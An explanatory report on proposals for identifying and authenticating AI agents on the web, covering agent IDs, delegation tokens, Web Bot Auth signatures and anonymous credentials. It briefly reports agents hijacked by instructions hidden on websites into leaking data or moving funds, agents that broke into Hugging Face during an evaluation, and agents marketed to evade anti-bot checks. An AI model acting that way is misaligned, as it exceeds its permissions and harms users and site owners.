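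Links between agents matter because an agent can split a job among sub-agents. A saved session would keep its ID when the user reloads it. If a session branches in two, each branch would get a new ID linked to the original. Users can easily evade these links, for example by copying the text of an old session into a new one.

### Attaching and verifying an ID

The operator's systems would attach the ID to each request the agent sends to a website and each message it sends to another agent. A person talking to the agent could see the ID by hovering over an icon. The encryption that websites already use would stop anyone from altering the ID in transit. The operator would sign the ID and also link it cryptographically to particular outputs, which would tie it to the right agent.

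A verified ID can still contain wrong information. Chan and colleagues note that by April 2024 OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described its safety testing. An ID that linked to that document would have passed every check even though the document described an older model.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses TRUSTe as an example of how certificates can mislead. The company certified websites' privacy practices but often did not check them. One study found that the certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones, presumably because the companies with the worst practices had the most to gain from a certificate.

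### Who would want agent IDs

Websites would use IDs mainly to deal with faulty agents. Suppose an agent that recommends films and shopping starts to flood discussion forums with spam. A forum can already block the agent's access key, but the agent can move on to another forum. If every forum sees the same ID, each can report it to the operator, which can find the agent and stop it. Chan and colleagues (2025) compare the ID to the number an operating system gives each running program so that it can stop one without shutting down the computer.

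The police would use IDs to trace a group of agents back to one person. In an example from the 2024 paper, a user tells an agent to run a telephone scam, and it creates sub-agents at several different AI companies to make the calls. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID with the call. When victims complain, investigators follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues admit that the police could probably trace the calls through internet addresses anyway, so the IDs might only save time. The scammer could also choose AI companies that don't issue IDs, unless telephone companies refused to connect agents without them.

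Websites could use agent IDs to serve agents better, but some would want the IDs so that they could block agents. Flanagan points out that an agent that compares prices and completes a purchase never sees an advertisement, which threatens some sites' business.

An agent's operator bears most of the burden of identification, so the parties that want IDs would have to offer something in return. A website could let identified agents skip CAPTCHAs or make more requests per minute. Chan and colleagues recommend only "limited experimentation", starting with large financial transactions and services that contact people. They also want agents without IDs to keep some access.

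According to the 2025 paper, IDs could also help attackers. If logs of agents' activity leaked, an attacker could identify the agents that handle the most money, see which websites they visit, and plant malicious instructions on one of those sites. A hijacked agent might hand over its user's data or transfer funds. Agents that nobody can recognise are harder to target, so IDs create a security risk even when they reveal nothing embarrassing.

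### Delegation from principal to agent

An agent ID shows which agent is making a request, but a bank also needs to know whether the customer authorized the request. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a chain of signed records linking the principal (here, the customer) to the agent and the agent to the action. The proposal extends the systems that already let people sign in to one website with an account from another.

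1. The user signs in to an identity provider, such as the company that runs their email, and gets a token that identifies them.
2. The user registers the agent with the provider. The agent gets its own token, which can hold an ID of the kind Chan and colleagues describe.
3. The user signs a *delegation token*. It contains references to the other two tokens, the limits on what the agent may do and an expiry date.
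4. The agent presents the tokens to a website. The website checks that they are genuine, that they match one another and that the request is within the limits.

If an agent overspends, the chain helps settle who is at fault. A valid delegation token that covers the purchase points to the user's instructions, while a purchase outside the limits points to the agent's operator or the shop that accepted it. The chain can't show that the agent understood its task, and a hijacked agent can still do harm within its limits.

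The limits therefore have to be precise. South and colleagues argue that written instructions to the agent are too ambiguous to rely on, and that ordinary software should enforce rules about which files, accounts and websites it can reach. A user might write that the agent can use the folders for one project but not financial folders. A language model turns this into a formal rule, and the user checks it. Asking the user to approve every action would be tiresome, and people who get too many requests start approving them without reading them.

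The identity provider can itself create a privacy problem. If websites check every token with the provider, it may be able to record everywhere a user's agents go. South and colleagues suggest *verifiable credentials* as an alternative. These are signed statements that the user or agent holds and can show in part, without contacting a central provider each time.

### Selective disclosure

Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, give partial showing a formal definition. Within one setting, such as a financial market, an agent's *partial identity* is every attribute that has a value for that agent. They sort the attributes into four groups: the model and its configuration, its measured behaviour, its cryptographic keys, and its owner and permissions. The agent's *profile* is what it reveals to a particular party:

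profile = {(identifier, its value)} ∪ {(a, value of a) : a ∈ A}

Here A is the set of extra attributes the agent chooses to show. In the paper's example, a compliance auditor needs to know that a trading agent exists and who owns it. The agent shows its own identifier and its owner's, but withholds its model's fingerprint and its response-time figures.

The agent can leave A empty, but it must always show the identifier. In another of the paper's examples, an agent uses the same identifier in a financial market and a supply chain. This kind of selective disclosure therefore hides fields without making the agent's activities harder to link.

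An operator could keep counterparties from linking an agent's activity by giving the agent a different identifier for each one and keeping the list that connects them, much as the FAA does with temporary aircraft addresses. But two forums that had trouble with the same agent could then no longer tell that it was the same one. Each would have to report the identifier it saw to the operator, which could see the connection, and this works only if the operator responds to complaints.

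### A purchasing agent before an acquisition

Marlow Pumps, an invented firm, secretly plans to buy Harrow Valves. Before making an offer, it gives an AI agent $40,000 to buy a credit report on Harrow, a survey of pollution around Harrow's factory, and nearby hotel rooms for four engineers. A software company with thousands of business customers runs the agent.

| Field | Value | Who needs it | What a rival would infer |
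|---|---|---|---|
| Type | AI agent | Every seller | Nothing about the bid |
| Operator | The software company | Every seller, to report faults | Very little, unless Marlow runs the agent itself |
| Principal | Marlow Pumps | Sellers that invoice or sign a contract; a court | That Marlow is interested in Harrow |
| Identifier | One string for the whole errand | The operator; each seller for its own order | That one buyer made all three purchases |
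| Parent agent | Marlow's acquisitions agent | The operator; investigators | Which department is behind the purchases |
| Spending limit | $40,000 | The payment company | How much more a seller could charge |
| Expiry date | March 31 | Sellers need to know only that it is valid today | Roughly when Marlow will bid |
| Past incidents | None | Sellers of risky or expensive goods | Little, unless the entries show dates and places |
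| Goal | Assess Harrow before an offer | Marlow and its agent | The whole plan |

The agent has to give Harrow's name to the company that sells the credit report, but it can hide who is asking and why. Several other fields can be reduced to a yes or no. For example, the seller of the survey needs proof that Marlow's permission covers a $9,000 order, but it doesn't need to know the $40,000 limit, which would give it a reason to raise the price.

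The identifier causes much of the damage, though it looks harmless. The hotel needs the engineers' names, and an online search would show where they work. If the agent uses the same identifier everywhere, anyone who obtains the three sellers' records can connect those names to the credit report and the survey.

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 2% chance that Marlow will bid for Harrow. A credit report only triples the odds, because suppliers and customers also buy such reports. The pollution survey multiplies the odds by ten and the hotel booking doubles them. Seen separately, the purchases would raise the estimate to about 6%, 17% and 4%. If the rival can link all three to Marlow, and the clues are independent, the odds rise sixtyfold and the estimate reaches 55%. Company jets revealed takeovers in much the same way in the study by Strohmeier and colleagues. Using a new identifier for each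 seller would make the purchases much harder to link, and sellers would lose almost nothing.

### Declaring intent

Marlow has to hide its goal above all, but in other settings the goal is the most useful thing an agent can declare. A receiver can look up an agent's record by name, but it needs to know what the agent plans to do in order to adjust its own plans. If two departments' agents are each about to order 500 filters for the same warehouse, knowing each other's names won't prevent the duplicate order. The three coding agents in Anthropic's experiment likewise needed to know one another's tasks. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) similarly argues that new identity systems on the web will show who a visitor is but not whether to let them in.

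A stated goal can also help the agent's principal. South and colleagues let the delegation token carry a summary of the goal, so a website can direct the agent to the right service.

A goal can reveal more than a record of actions, as with the job-hunting traveller in Flanagan's example. Dealings through an agent may also show which decisions a person was willing to delegate. No single party to a transaction is likely to need all of this information. A seller that learns of a constraint can exploit it, for example by charging more to a traveller who must arrive by Tuesday.

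Much of the benefit comes from declaring the agent's next action, which usually reveals less than its purpose. An agent could tell a website that it will read 200 pages in the next hour and buy nothing. The website can prepare for the traffic without learning why the agent wants the pages, just as a car's safety message gives its speed but not its destination. The website can also check the declaration by counting pages. It can't check a stated purpose, because a signature proves who made the statement but not that it's true. Unlike a hotel, a supplier of dangerous chemicals has good reason to ask for a purpose anyway and to demand evidence for it.

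### Limiting the action whoever asks

A service can also protect itself without knowing who or what is making a request. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for leaders of public services and established businesses, recommends checking an agent's credentials when it has them and limiting any action with serious consequences. A service can cap spending, ask the customer again before an unusual or irreversible step, send a receipt and offer a way to undo the result.

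These limits are necessary because many agents will work inside the customer's own browser or phone. The service then receives the same login and device signals it would get from the customer. Loosemore concludes that a valid login is evidence of control over an account but does not prove that a person took the action.

This approach protects privacy better than IDs do. A $500 cap on transfers works equally well against a confused agent, a thief and a careless human, and none of them has to reveal anything new. In the acquisition example, a seller that takes payment in advance has little need to know Marlow's spending limit, incident history or goal.

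Limits on actions work less well when the harm cannot be reversed. Unlike a payment, which a bank can return, the disclosure of a medical record to an agent's operator can't be undone. A cap on each account also does little against someone who controls a thousand accounts. Extra confirmations slow down every customer, including those who have never used an agent.

Neither IDs nor caps solve the problem of volume. Loosemore cites a Dutch municipality where objections to property valuations rose by 400% after a company began offering to file them with AI. Even if each objection was lawful and correctly identified, officials still had to read it. He is also unsure whether methods developed for payments will suit benefits, health or housing, where a wrong decision is harder to measure in money.

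### What deployed agents disclose

Few agents offered websites much to check at the end of 2025. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* records these practices among 30 widely used agents:

| Practice | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented disclosure by default that it is an AI | 21 |
| No clear statement on how it accesses websites | 16 |
| Publishes a stable software label and its internet addresses | 7 |
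| Uses the label of an ordinary Chrome browser | 6 |
| Supports watermarks on the media it generates | 3 |
| Signs its web requests | 1 |

Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Platforms that let businesses build their own agents generally left it to the business to tell people they were dealing with an AI. Some developers promoted their agents' ability to pass as people. Browser Use advertised that its agent could get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human". Perplexity argued that its assistant was like a human assistant working for the user, and so did not have to follow websites' rules for bots. Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent.

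The figures describe what companies documented, not how their agents behaved. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, the researchers used only public information and ran no experiments on the agents. They asked the companies for corrections, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments. Some of the 21 agents may therefore disclose that they are AI even though their developers have not documented it.

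A newer and larger count suggests that verifiable identification was still rare in 2026. eCommerceNews reported in August that D3 Research had examined 2,175 known agents and found that 95.8% gave websites no way to verify their identity beyond a name. The count includes services that only collect web content, so it is not directly comparable with the Index.

### Could IDs become a tool of mass control?

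A government could use agent IDs to block its critics' agents, just as a bank can use them to block a faulty one. The danger grows as the issuer collects more information. To certify that a personal agent is safe, an issuer might want to inspect its instructions and memory, which could include the user's illnesses, travel plans and relationships. A state that ran or controlled the issuer would then have detailed records of users' private lives, already linked to their names.

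Chan and colleagues concede that governments could use IDs to try to impose rules on particular agents, and that companies could use them to rank users and wrongly deny some of them service. They also expect pressure to add more information to IDs over time. If identified agents come to deal mainly with one another, people may have to accept an ID or lose access to much of the internet.

Proponents' main reply is that IDs need not be universal or public. The 2025 paper suggests that the link between an agent and a legal person might be visible only to authorised parties, or might show only that some real person is responsible. A law could also require detailed IDs for companies' agents but let personal agents use pseudonyms, with only a court able to identify the person behind them. Companies already have to register and keep accounts, so detailed IDs would give the state less new information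 about them than about private individuals.

This reply is convincing for a bank's trading agent, but less so for a personal assistant. Its safeguards are policies, which a later government could change without rebuilding the system. Some designers therefore want the technology itself to limit the authorities' power. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026), an individual's proposal for an internet standard, would give each agent a permanent identifier in one global registry, and nobody could erase or revoke that identifier. At the proposal's strongest levels of assurance, each identity would need its own physical security device, so creating thousands of false identities would be expensive.

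Drake's design would make it harder for an authority to abolish an agent's identity, but a government could still order banks and websites to refuse that agent. A permanent identifier makes it easier to connect an agent's actions over many years. The design does not require a human operator, so an identifier alone would not guarantee that anyone could be held responsible.

### Agents that will not cooperate

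The most dangerous agents have the least reason to carry an ID. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 sent no standard signal identifying OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later described the intrusion as "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models", according to DW.

An operator can attach IDs to its agents' traffic whether or not the agents cooperate, but only while that traffic passes through systems the operator controls. Someone who runs an agent on their own computer can leave the ID out. A malicious agent can also steal another agent's credentials or get an identified agent to act for it.

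IDs could still help indirectly, because a missing ID becomes more suspicious as more honest agents carry one. Suppose that 1% of agents are malicious and that none of these carries an ID. If 4% of honest agents carry one, about 1% of the agents without IDs are malicious, so a website learns almost nothing from a missing ID. If 95% of honest agents carry one, the share rises to about 17%. A website would then have good reason to slow down or check agents without IDs, but about five in six of those agents would still be honest.

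Many of those honest agents would probably belong to people who run their own software. To keep these users from being shut out, Chan and colleagues suggest a free, automatic service that would issue IDs to their agents, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which gives websites the certificates they need for secure connections. But if the service issued IDs without checking who was asking, malicious users could get them just as easily, and websites could again infer very little from a missing ID.

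## Signed and anonymous requests on the web

Web Bot Auth is a proposed internet standard by which automated clients sign their web requests, and several large companies already use it. It reveals less than an instance-level ID would, because a company can use the same key for every copy of its agent. The website then learns which company's agent is visiting but not which customer sent it. Engineers are also working on codes for individual accounts, for websites that want to know more, and on credentials that limit a client's requests without identifying it, for bot operators who want to reveal less.

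Websites have usually recognised bots by their software labels and internet addresses, neither of which is reliable. A bot could instead share a password with each site it visits, but this would require a separate arrangement with each one. In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, Meunier and Major (2026) propose signatures as a better method. Meunier works for Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, and Major works for Google.

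### One signed request

Suppose Fernway, an invented company, runs a shopping agent, and a customer asks the agent to check the price of a kettle. Fernway has already created a pair of keys. It keeps the private key on its servers and publishes the public key in a *key directory*, a file at a fixed place on its website. Only someone with the private key can make a signature, which anyone can then check with the public key.

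The agent asks the shop for the kettle page and adds three headers, which are lines of information that travel with a web request. They contain the signature, a list of what the signature covers, and the address of Fernway's directory. The signature covers these items:

| Signed item | Value in the example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Site | The shop's domain name | The signature fails at any other site |
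| Key directory | Fernway's domain name | Nobody can present the request as another company's |
| Time created | 10:00:00 | The shop can see how old the signature is |
| Expiry | 10:01:00 | A stolen copy soon stops working |
| Key fingerprint | A code calculated from the public key | The shop knows which key to use |
| Tag | "web-bot-auth" | The shop can ignore signatures made for other purposes |

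Fernway can also sign the page address and request type, but it doesn't have to. If it omits both, anyone who obtains the headers can attach them to a different request to the same shop, such as an order, until the signature expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of at most 24 hours. Cloudflare suggests about a minute, because it does not check whether it has seen a signature before, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*.

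The shop then checks the request:

1. It reads the directory's address and fetches the public keys, unless it already has a recent copy.
2. It finds the key with the right fingerprint among those published at Fernway's address. If it accepted any key it had ever seen, an impostor could sign with a different key and give Fernway's name.
3. It uses the key to check the signature and makes sure the signature has not expired.
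4. It decides what to do with the request under its own rules.

If Fernway's directory is offline, the shop may be unable to check the signature. Meunier and Major advise sites to treat such a request as unverified rather than false, because otherwise one outage would make every honest Fernway agent look like an impostor.

The protocol has no way to revoke a stolen key. Fernway can remove the key from its directory, but each site accepts the key until the site's copy of the directory expires. If sites keep their copies for a day, a thief could keep signing as Fernway for up to a day after Fernway noticed the theft. The system for connected cars, in contrast, publishes a list that lets other cars reject cars that have been excluded.

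### What the shop knows

A valid signature proves that someone who holds Fernway's private key signed those items. It identifies a web domain rather than a company, so the shop has to know from some other source that Fernway owns the domain. This is easy for a well-known company, but a fraudster can register a similar domain, publish a key there and send requests with valid signatures.

The shop doesn't learn who the customer is, why the agent wants the page or whether the customer authorised the visit. It also can't tell whether the agent is safe, because Fernway's servers will sign the agent's requests as usual even if an attacker has hijacked it with instructions hidden on another website. Meunier and Major mention that an agent could add a signed statement of its intent, but the shop would still have to take it on trust.

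An operator with a bad record can also abandon its domain for a new one. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this. The protocol is for honest clients that want sites to recognise them, so a signature is most informative when the sender has a reputation it wants to keep.

A missing signature is even less informative. Most web requests are unsigned, and Meunier and Major write that a site should conclude nothing about a sender from the lack of a signature, not even that the sender is automated. That is right while few agents sign, but if nearly all honest agents signed, a missing signature would become more suspicious, as would a missing agent ID if nearly all honest agents used one.

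### The state of the standard in late 2026

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, approved a working group on bot authentication in October 2025. The group's documents initially met resistance. At a meeting in Montreal that November, the engineers Eric Rescorla, Martin Thomson and Brian Campbell asked it to define the problem and the uses before going further, according to the minutes (IETF, 2025). Jonathan Hoyland warned that anyone could host someone else's public key at their own address. The current design reduces that danger by making the agent sign the key directory's address, which someone who copies the key can't change without breaking the signature.

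The group adopted the draft by Meunier and Major on September 1, 2026. Web Bot Auth was still a draft after the IETF met again in San Francisco from November 14 to 20. The September version expires on March 5, 2027 unless the group replaces it.

Companies adopted the protocol before its text was final. OpenAI signs requests from its ChatGPT agent, and Amazon signs requests from agents that other companies run on its service. Visa and Mastercard have built payment schemes for agents that use the same signatures. Google is more cautious, Rijo reports. It calls its use of the protocol experimental, signs only some requests, and tells websites to keep relying mainly on internet address checks.

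Meta's personal agent, Muse, browses and shops from cloud servers, and until October 2026 it did not identify itself to websites. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Jérôme Segura of DataDome, which sells bot detection, first saw signed requests from Muse and from one of Meta's web crawlers around October 12. Meta made no announcement. At the end of October, Segura was still seeing only a "relatively small number" of signed requests, though he gave no percentage. DataDome therefore still needed other ways to recognise Muse, and an unsigned visitor to a site could still be one of Meta's agents.

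Slides about Google's reCAPTCHA service from an IETF meeting in July 2025 describe agents as "guilty by association", because anti-abuse systems spend much of their effort looking for automation. Signing its requests gives such a system a reason to let an agent through. But signing is voluntary, and Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity raises the separate legal question of whether a website can require an agent to identify itself.

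### Blocking one account behind a shared agent

Suppose 50,000 of the shop's customers use Fernway's agent and one of them keeps placing fraudulent orders. Web Bot Auth shows the shop that all the orders come through Fernway. If the shop blocks Fernway, it loses the other 49,999 customers too.

In November 2026 Cloudflare offered its customers a way to act against one account without blocking everyone else who uses the same agent. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes how a website can do this with a *hashed user ID*. Cloudflare had already introduced the ID as a defence against stolen and fake accounts, and in October its *Follow the thread* (2026) announced a dashboard for investigating such accounts with it.

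When a customer logs in to the shop, directly or through an agent, the request passes through Cloudflare's network, and Cloudflare computes a hash of the login name and the shop's domain. A hash is a scrambled code that is always the same for the same text. According to Cloudflare's *Account abuse protection*, the code is specific to each site, so the same person has one code at the shop and a different one at an airline. The shop can write a rule that blocks a particular code.

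The code links everything an account does at one site. If a customer visits the shop in a browser on Monday, through Muse on Tuesday and through Fernway's agent on Wednesday, all three visits have the same code. The shop could work this out from its own login records, but the code lets its security staff follow an account through their traffic logs without seeing the name. The shop and the airline can't match the customer by comparing codes. Cloudflare could connect the codes because it handles the logins at both sites, so customers have to trust it not to.

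A hashed user ID doesn't help against someone who never logs in, and a blocked fraudster can open another account and get a new ID. It works best where an account is hard to replace, for example because it has a long purchase history or a verified bank card. The shop may also block an innocent customer's account if an attacker hijacks Fernway's agent while it is logged in for that customer, because the abuse comes from that account.

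A year earlier, Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) had argued that extending Web Bot Auth from agent platforms to the people who use them would create an "unacceptable privacy risk". Hashed user IDs are less intrusive, since they change from site to site and cover only people who have logged in. But they don't help a site that wants to limit each visitor's requests to a public page without asking for a login.

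### How an anonymous credential works

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes giving bots anonymous credentials, so that a site can tell that a bot belongs to an approved group but not which member it is. This is meant to let the site limit the load from bots while making it hard to discriminate against a particular one. Rescorla was one of the engineers who had questioned the working group's plans in Montreal.

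A bot first registers with an *anchor*, an organisation that checks whether the bot meets a published policy. The anchor might require a registered company, a domain name or a payment of $100. It then gives the bot a signed *endorsement*, which the bot can use at any number of sites.

On its first visit to a site, the bot uses the endorsement to get a credential from the site or a service working for it. The bot sends a *zero-knowledge proof* rather than the endorsement itself. This is a calculation that convinces the receiver that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The site learns that the anchor has approved this bot and that the bot has not already used its endorsement there during the current period, such as an hour or a day. It then issues a credential with a limit on the number of requests. All bots approved by the same anchor must get the same limit because the site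 can't tell them apart.

The site detects a second attempt with a *nullifier*, a code the bot must calculate from its endorsement, the site's domain and the current period. The code is the same each time the bot tries that site in that period, so the site can spot a repeat. The code is different at another site, so two sites can't use it to recognise the same bot.

The bot must also get a signature from an issuer that never sees what it is signing, or the issuer could recognise the credential later. The simplest method is a *blind signature*, which Cloudflare already uses for single-use tokens under a standard called Privacy Pass. In the RSA version, the issuer publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. To get a signature on a token number m, the client picks a random number r and sends

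b = m × rᵉ mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. The issuer returns bᵈ mod n, which equals mᵈ × r mod n. The client divides by r, leaving mᵈ, a valid signature on m.

For example, let n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7. The client wants a signature on m = 5 and picks r = 2. It computes 5 × 2³ = 40 and sends the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 7. The issuer sees only the 7 and returns 7⁷ mod 33 = 28. The client divides by 2 and gets the signature, 14, which anyone can check because 14³ mod 33 = 5. When the client later shows the pair (5, 14) to a website, the issuer can't connect it with the 7, because a different r could have turned any other suitable token number into 7. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long and scramble m first.

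### A limit of 100 requests

Suppose a newspaper archive wants to allow each client 100 requests an hour. An AI company could give each of its users 100 single-use tokens an hour. The archive accepts a token if its signature is valid and the token has not been used before. After 100 requests, the user has no tokens left for that hour, and the archive does not need to know who the user is to enforce the limit.

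Issuing 100 tokens takes a lot of data, about 50 kilobytes, because each token adds about half a kilobyte to the exchange with the issuer. Those 100 tokens also have to cover every site the user visits, because using the same token at two sites would show that they had the same visitor.

*Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (ARC), one of two newer designs that Cloudflare is helping to develop, avoid both problems. The client gets a single credential containing a secret and numbers its requests from 1 to 100. For each one it calculates a tag, in outline as follows:

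tag = F(secret, site, request number)

It also proves that the tag comes from a valid credential. The 100 tags look unrelated to anyone who doesn't know the secret. To make a 101st request, the client would have to use a number above 100, which the archive refuses, or repeat an old number, which gives a tag the archive has already received. The archive can therefore enforce the limit without knowing which tags come from the same client. If the number itself is visible, the client should choose unused numbers at random, because consecutive numbers such as 41 and 42 would link its requests. The same secret gives different tags at another site, so the client has another 100 requests there.

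Cloudflare found that issuing an ARC credential good for 1,000 requests took less than a kilobyte of data in all. But a server needed about 740 microseconds to check each use, compared with 37 for a single-use RSA token. With ARC, a busy site would use fewer resources to issue credentials but more to check them.

If a researcher's agent reads 60 pages of the archive in an hour, the archive receives 60 valid tags and can't tell whether they came from one client or 60. A company that wants to copy a million pages in a day needs 417 credentials, because each one allows 2,400 requests a day. If the anchor charges $100 for each registration and checks who is registering, the credentials cost $41,700 and require a lot of paperwork. If registration is free and automatic, the limit is only a minor obstacle. The company could also spread the copying over a week and use 60 credentials, which the archive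 might not mind, since its servers would be under much less strain.

### What a site gives up

An ordinary limit on the number of requests works badly against a client that does harm with few requests. If the archive recognises the first of a client's 100 requests as an attack, it can refuse that request but cannot identify the other 99. Neither single-use tokens nor ARC credentials can be cancelled individually once the client has them.

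The second of Cloudflare's newer designs, *Anonymous Credit Tokens* (ACT), deals with part of this problem. Each credential contains a hidden balance. The client proves that the balance is high enough and hands the credential over, and the site returns a new one with a lower balance. The site can deduct different amounts for different requests. If it deducts one credit for an ordinary page and 25 for a suspicious login attempt, a client that starts with 100 credits can read 100 pages or make four suspicious attempts. After an obvious attack, the site can refuse to return a credential. The design slows clients down because they have to wait for each new credential before they can send the next request.

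Even then, under the scheme Rescorla and Barnes propose, the attacker can use the same endorsement to get a fresh credential in the next period. The site can't ask the anchor to expel the attacker, because neither of them knows which client was responsible. With identity escrow, an authority could recover the attacker's name after a serious crime, but this scheme has no such authority.

| | Signed request | Hashed user ID | Anonymous credential |
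|---|---|---|---|
| What the site learns | The operator's domain | Which visits belong to one account | That an approved client is within its limit |
| Can it link two visits? | Only to the same operator | Yes, at that site | No |
| Can it block one offender? | Only with everyone else who uses that operator | Yes, until the offender opens a new account | Not by name, and only until the next period |
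| Does it work without a login? | Yes | No | Yes |

Rescorla and Barnes list other losses. A site can't keep lists of particular bots to allow or refuse, or review what one bot has done over time. Patterns spread over many requests become harder to see. If someone spreads 5,000 password guesses over 50 credentials, each credential stays within a limit of 100, and the site can't tell from the credentials that the guesses belong together. Clients can also trade allowances. If one client uses only the archive and another only a map service, each can lend the other its unused credential, and each then gets 200 requests at the site it uses.

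Anonymity has limits too. A client can hide only among the other clients of its anchor, so an anchor with three clients offers very little protection. The site can still see internet addresses, and 60 requests in a minute from the same address probably come from one sender. A dishonest anchor could mark its clients by using a different key for each. The proposal is also at an early stage, and Rescorla and Barnes warn that it has had little security analysis. They also note that the nullifier in the system they build on doesn't yet seem to include the site's identity, an omission that could prevent a bot from using its endorsement at more than one site.

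### Can a system be decentralised, anonymous and accountable?

Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) describes a trilemma in which a system for controlling access can be any two of decentralised, anonymous and accountable, but not all three. A decentralised system has no single body that decides who may take part. In an anonymous system, a site can't identify its visitors. In an accountable system, a visitor who misbehaves faces consequences.

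Cloudflare considers each pairing of decentralisation, anonymity and accountability. The ordinary web is decentralised and anonymous, so a blocked visitor can come back under another address. Signing in with an account from another company gives decentralisation and accountability, but that company learns where its users go. Combining anonymity with accountability requires someone to make and enforce rules, and Cloudflare knows of no widely used system that provides both for the same party. The closest example it has found is the certificate system for secure websites, which holds websites accountable but not their visitors. Browsers can stop accepting certificates from a company that breaks the rules.

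Connected cars support Cloudflare's claim. Their rotating certificates hide each car's identity and still let the authorities exclude a bad car, but only because a few central organisations run the scheme. The sign-in example is less convincing, since most people who sign in that way use an account from one of a few large companies. Web Bot Auth is a better example of a decentralised system without anonymity, because anyone with a domain can publish a key. But an operator that can abandon its domain is not very accountable, so giving up anonymity doesn't guarantee accountability.

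Anonymous credentials are the hardest case, because several independent anchors could issue them, and more decentralisation then means weaker control. Suppose the archive accepts one anchor and allows each client 100 requests an hour. If it accepts five, a client that registers with all of them gets 500. The archive could cut the limit to 20 for each anchor, but an honest client with only one endorsement would then get 20. The anchors could compare client lists to catch duplicates, but they would then be acting as one central authority.

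This is a trade-off, not an impossibility. A limit of 500 requests an hour may be acceptable to a newspaper archive but far too high for a bank's login page. The trade-off also depends on what counts as accountability. A cap stops a client from taking more than its share, and anonymous credentials can support a cap when there are several anchors. But lasting punishment for a particular offender requires some shared authority. Cloudflare offers the trilemma as an observation, without proof, and its own aim of a private, open and accountable system makes sense only if a system can have a useful amount of all three.

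### The objection from the open web

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, objects to where bot authentication may lead. In *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, Noble (2026) accepts that protecting sites from overly aggressive bots could improve the internet. But EFF warns that once sites can reliably identify bots, they can block anyone they like, including competitors, dissidents and people who haven't paid.

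The draft by Meunier and Major does not make signing compulsory, and they write that it gives sites no grounds for treating unsigned requests differently. EFF worries that sites will do so anyway. If many sites admit only bots on an approved list, bots will in practice have to sign their requests and get onto the list.

This would harm several groups. Journalists and researchers use automated tools to find security flaws and investigate discrimination. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, uses them to preserve old versions of websites. Start-ups and small archives may not be able to pay for licences that a large AI company can easily afford. EFF also mentions tools for people with disabilities and services that compare prices.

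The objection is strongest for investigations, because a signature can spoil the evidence. Suppose a reporter wants to know whether an airline charges more in poor neighbourhoods. Her program has to look like an ordinary customer in each place. If it signs its requests in the newspaper's name, the airline can show it different prices. Meunier and Major list "providing different content to bots" among the uses of their protocol. A site could do this honestly, for example to send a simpler page, or to deceive an inspector.

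The objection is weaker for archivists. Site operators already know the Internet Archive, which has little reason to hide its identity, and signing would help them distinguish its crawler from impostors. The Archive's problem would be operators who recognised its crawler and refused it anyway. A start-up can sign just as easily, since a key and a domain cost very little, but operators who have never heard of the company learn almost nothing from its signature.

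Anonymous credentials would answer part of EFF's case. A site that accepted them could not single out the reporter from the anchor's other clients, though it could still show all of them different prices than it shows people. The site could also demand payment from every bot, and the anchor could refuse to register someone it disliked. Cloudflare admits that once sites can ask for anonymous proof of one thing, such as a solved puzzle, they can ask for proof of other things, such as an approved phone, and shut out people who don't have one.

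### The cost to websites

Site owners reply that open access costs them money. Rescorla and Barnes cite reports that bots account for about 35% of Wikimedia's traffic and more than half of the traffic Cloudflare sees. EFF concedes that AI bots can slow sites down or knock them offline, and that some sites can't afford the extra capacity.

Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), published on November 5, adds problems that arise when agents act for customers. Rijo's account of it lists 14, nearly all of which fall on the website. A customer may dispute a purchase that an agent made. An agent may read an article without anyone seeing the advertisements that pay for it. Agents also work day and night, run in parallel and tolerate delays that would make a person give up, while sites plan their capacity and income around human limits. Cloudflare proposes that a site and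 its customer should have the same relationship and duties whether or not an agent stands between them.

Sites also argue that refusing authentication would not keep the web open. A site that can't distinguish a careful bot from a destructive one still has to protect itself with blunt tools, such as slowing everyone down, setting puzzles, blocking shared IP addresses or requiring an account before showing any page. People who use privacy services or browse on phones already suffer more from these measures. Cloudflare expects more sites to demand logins, or to sell their content directly to AI companies, if nothing better is available.

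This reply justifies limits on load better than it justifies identification. A site can limit requests to a strained server without identifying who sent them, and so without gaining the power to single out a critic. In a disputed purchase, the shop does need to know whose order it was, but the customer has normally logged in and paid by then. Lost advertising is the hardest case. The publisher loses the same revenue whether the agent is anonymous or signed, but a site that wants to charge particular companies for access has to know which company is asking.

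### Cloudflare's commercial interest

Cloudflare sells services that depend on this kind of identification. On July 1, 2025, it began accepting signatures as proof of identity in its programme for verified bots and opened a trial of "pay per crawl", which lets sites charge bots for access. Hashed user IDs are part of a product for large customers who also buy its bot management service. That product is initially free for a limited period.

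Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* supports the signatures but criticises Cloudflare for using them as an access pass. A bot's operator has to apply to Cloudflare, meet its policy and send enough traffic, and Cloudflare removes bots that become inactive. A university crawler that runs once a year could easily fail the traffic requirement. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* describes the standard as honest identification and non-abusive behaviour, but Cloudflare itself decides which bots meet it.

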